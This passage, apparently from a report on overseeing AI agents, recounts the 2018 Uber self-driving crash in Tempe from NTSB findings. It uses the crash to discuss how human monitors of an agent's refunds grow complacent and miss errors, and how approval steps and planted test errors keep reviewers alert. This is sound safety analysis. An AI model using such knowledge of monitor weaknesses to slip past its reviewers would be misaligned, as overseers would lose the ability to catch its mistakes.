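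The symptoms also differ. Only 44 of the 198 failures (22%) were incorrect results, while 76% of agent-framework bug reports described incorrect behaviour. Unit tests also can't reliably reproduce failures that depend on the model. The findings therefore apply best to the harness, including the code that carries out the monitor's decisions.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a car Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The system was still in development, and Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

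The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The alert time given below comes from *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
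| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Also classifies her as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicts her path correctly | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Has no emergency braking available | Looks back at the road |
| About 0.2 | Alerts the operator | Looking at the road |
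| 0.02 | Still moving at about 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The sensors had detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 100 metres away, so the failure was in how the software handled the data. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. According to *Blind Spot*, the software also restarted its tracking whenever it changed its classification of her. It therefore lost the record of her movement that would have shown she was walking into the car's path.

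Uber could have anticipated this hazard. A brick path crossed the wide median, which had four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. The city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day, although a nearby concert may have raised the number. A closed-track test with a dummy and a bicycle crossing away from a crosswalk might have exposed the flaw without endangering anyone.

#### What Uber had switched off or removed

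The car was a Volvo with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both while its own system was driving, and did not fully replace them. Uber's system was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe rather than prevent it. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, so it relied on the operator to respond.

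*Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because the manoeuvres were known to be erratic. False alarms are dangerous in a car because sudden braking can cause a collision. But without the automatic response, safety depended more on the human operator, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. According to Fortune (2019), it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

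#### Why the operator did not act in time

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a set route. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

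Visual Expert, a commentator's website, criticises this ranking because research shows that people become less vigilant after watching automation for even a short time. The NTSB itself describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. If the lapse was typical, Uber should have planned for it. The operator's choice to watch a show still mattered, but a different operator would not have solved the problem.

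Uber also had a camera inside each car that recorded the operator, but the company rarely reviewed the footage. Even a small random sample could have shown how often its human monitors looked away. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began checking operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but that claim relies on hindsight, as do OpenAI's replays of known failures.

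#### From a driver to an agent's reviewer

Complacency probably affects people who review agents too, so better testing can make monitoring less effective. Suppose better testing cuts the refund agent's wrong payments from ten a day to one. If its reviewers then see so few mistakes that they catch only 50% of them instead of 90%, the wrong payments that get through fall only from one a day to one every two days. The testing is still worthwhile, but it prevents less harm than the shop expected. Planting a few wrong refunds among the real ones would show whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

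An agent's reviewer can take more time to decide than the operator in Tempe could, because the harness can hold a €400 refund until an employee approves it. The reviewer's job is harder in other respects. The operator could have seen Herzberg by looking through the windscreen, but a reviewer may see only what the harness displays, including its wrong delivery date. Without an approval step, an agent can also finish hundreds of actions in the time a person takes to read one.

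Road safety also has an independent investigator, the NTSB, which can examine the vehicle's data and publish findings about the company. In Tempe, the NTSB examined how Uber supervised its operators, and its findings explain much of why the human monitor failed. The agreed scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion excluded the equivalent question of how well OpenAI responded.
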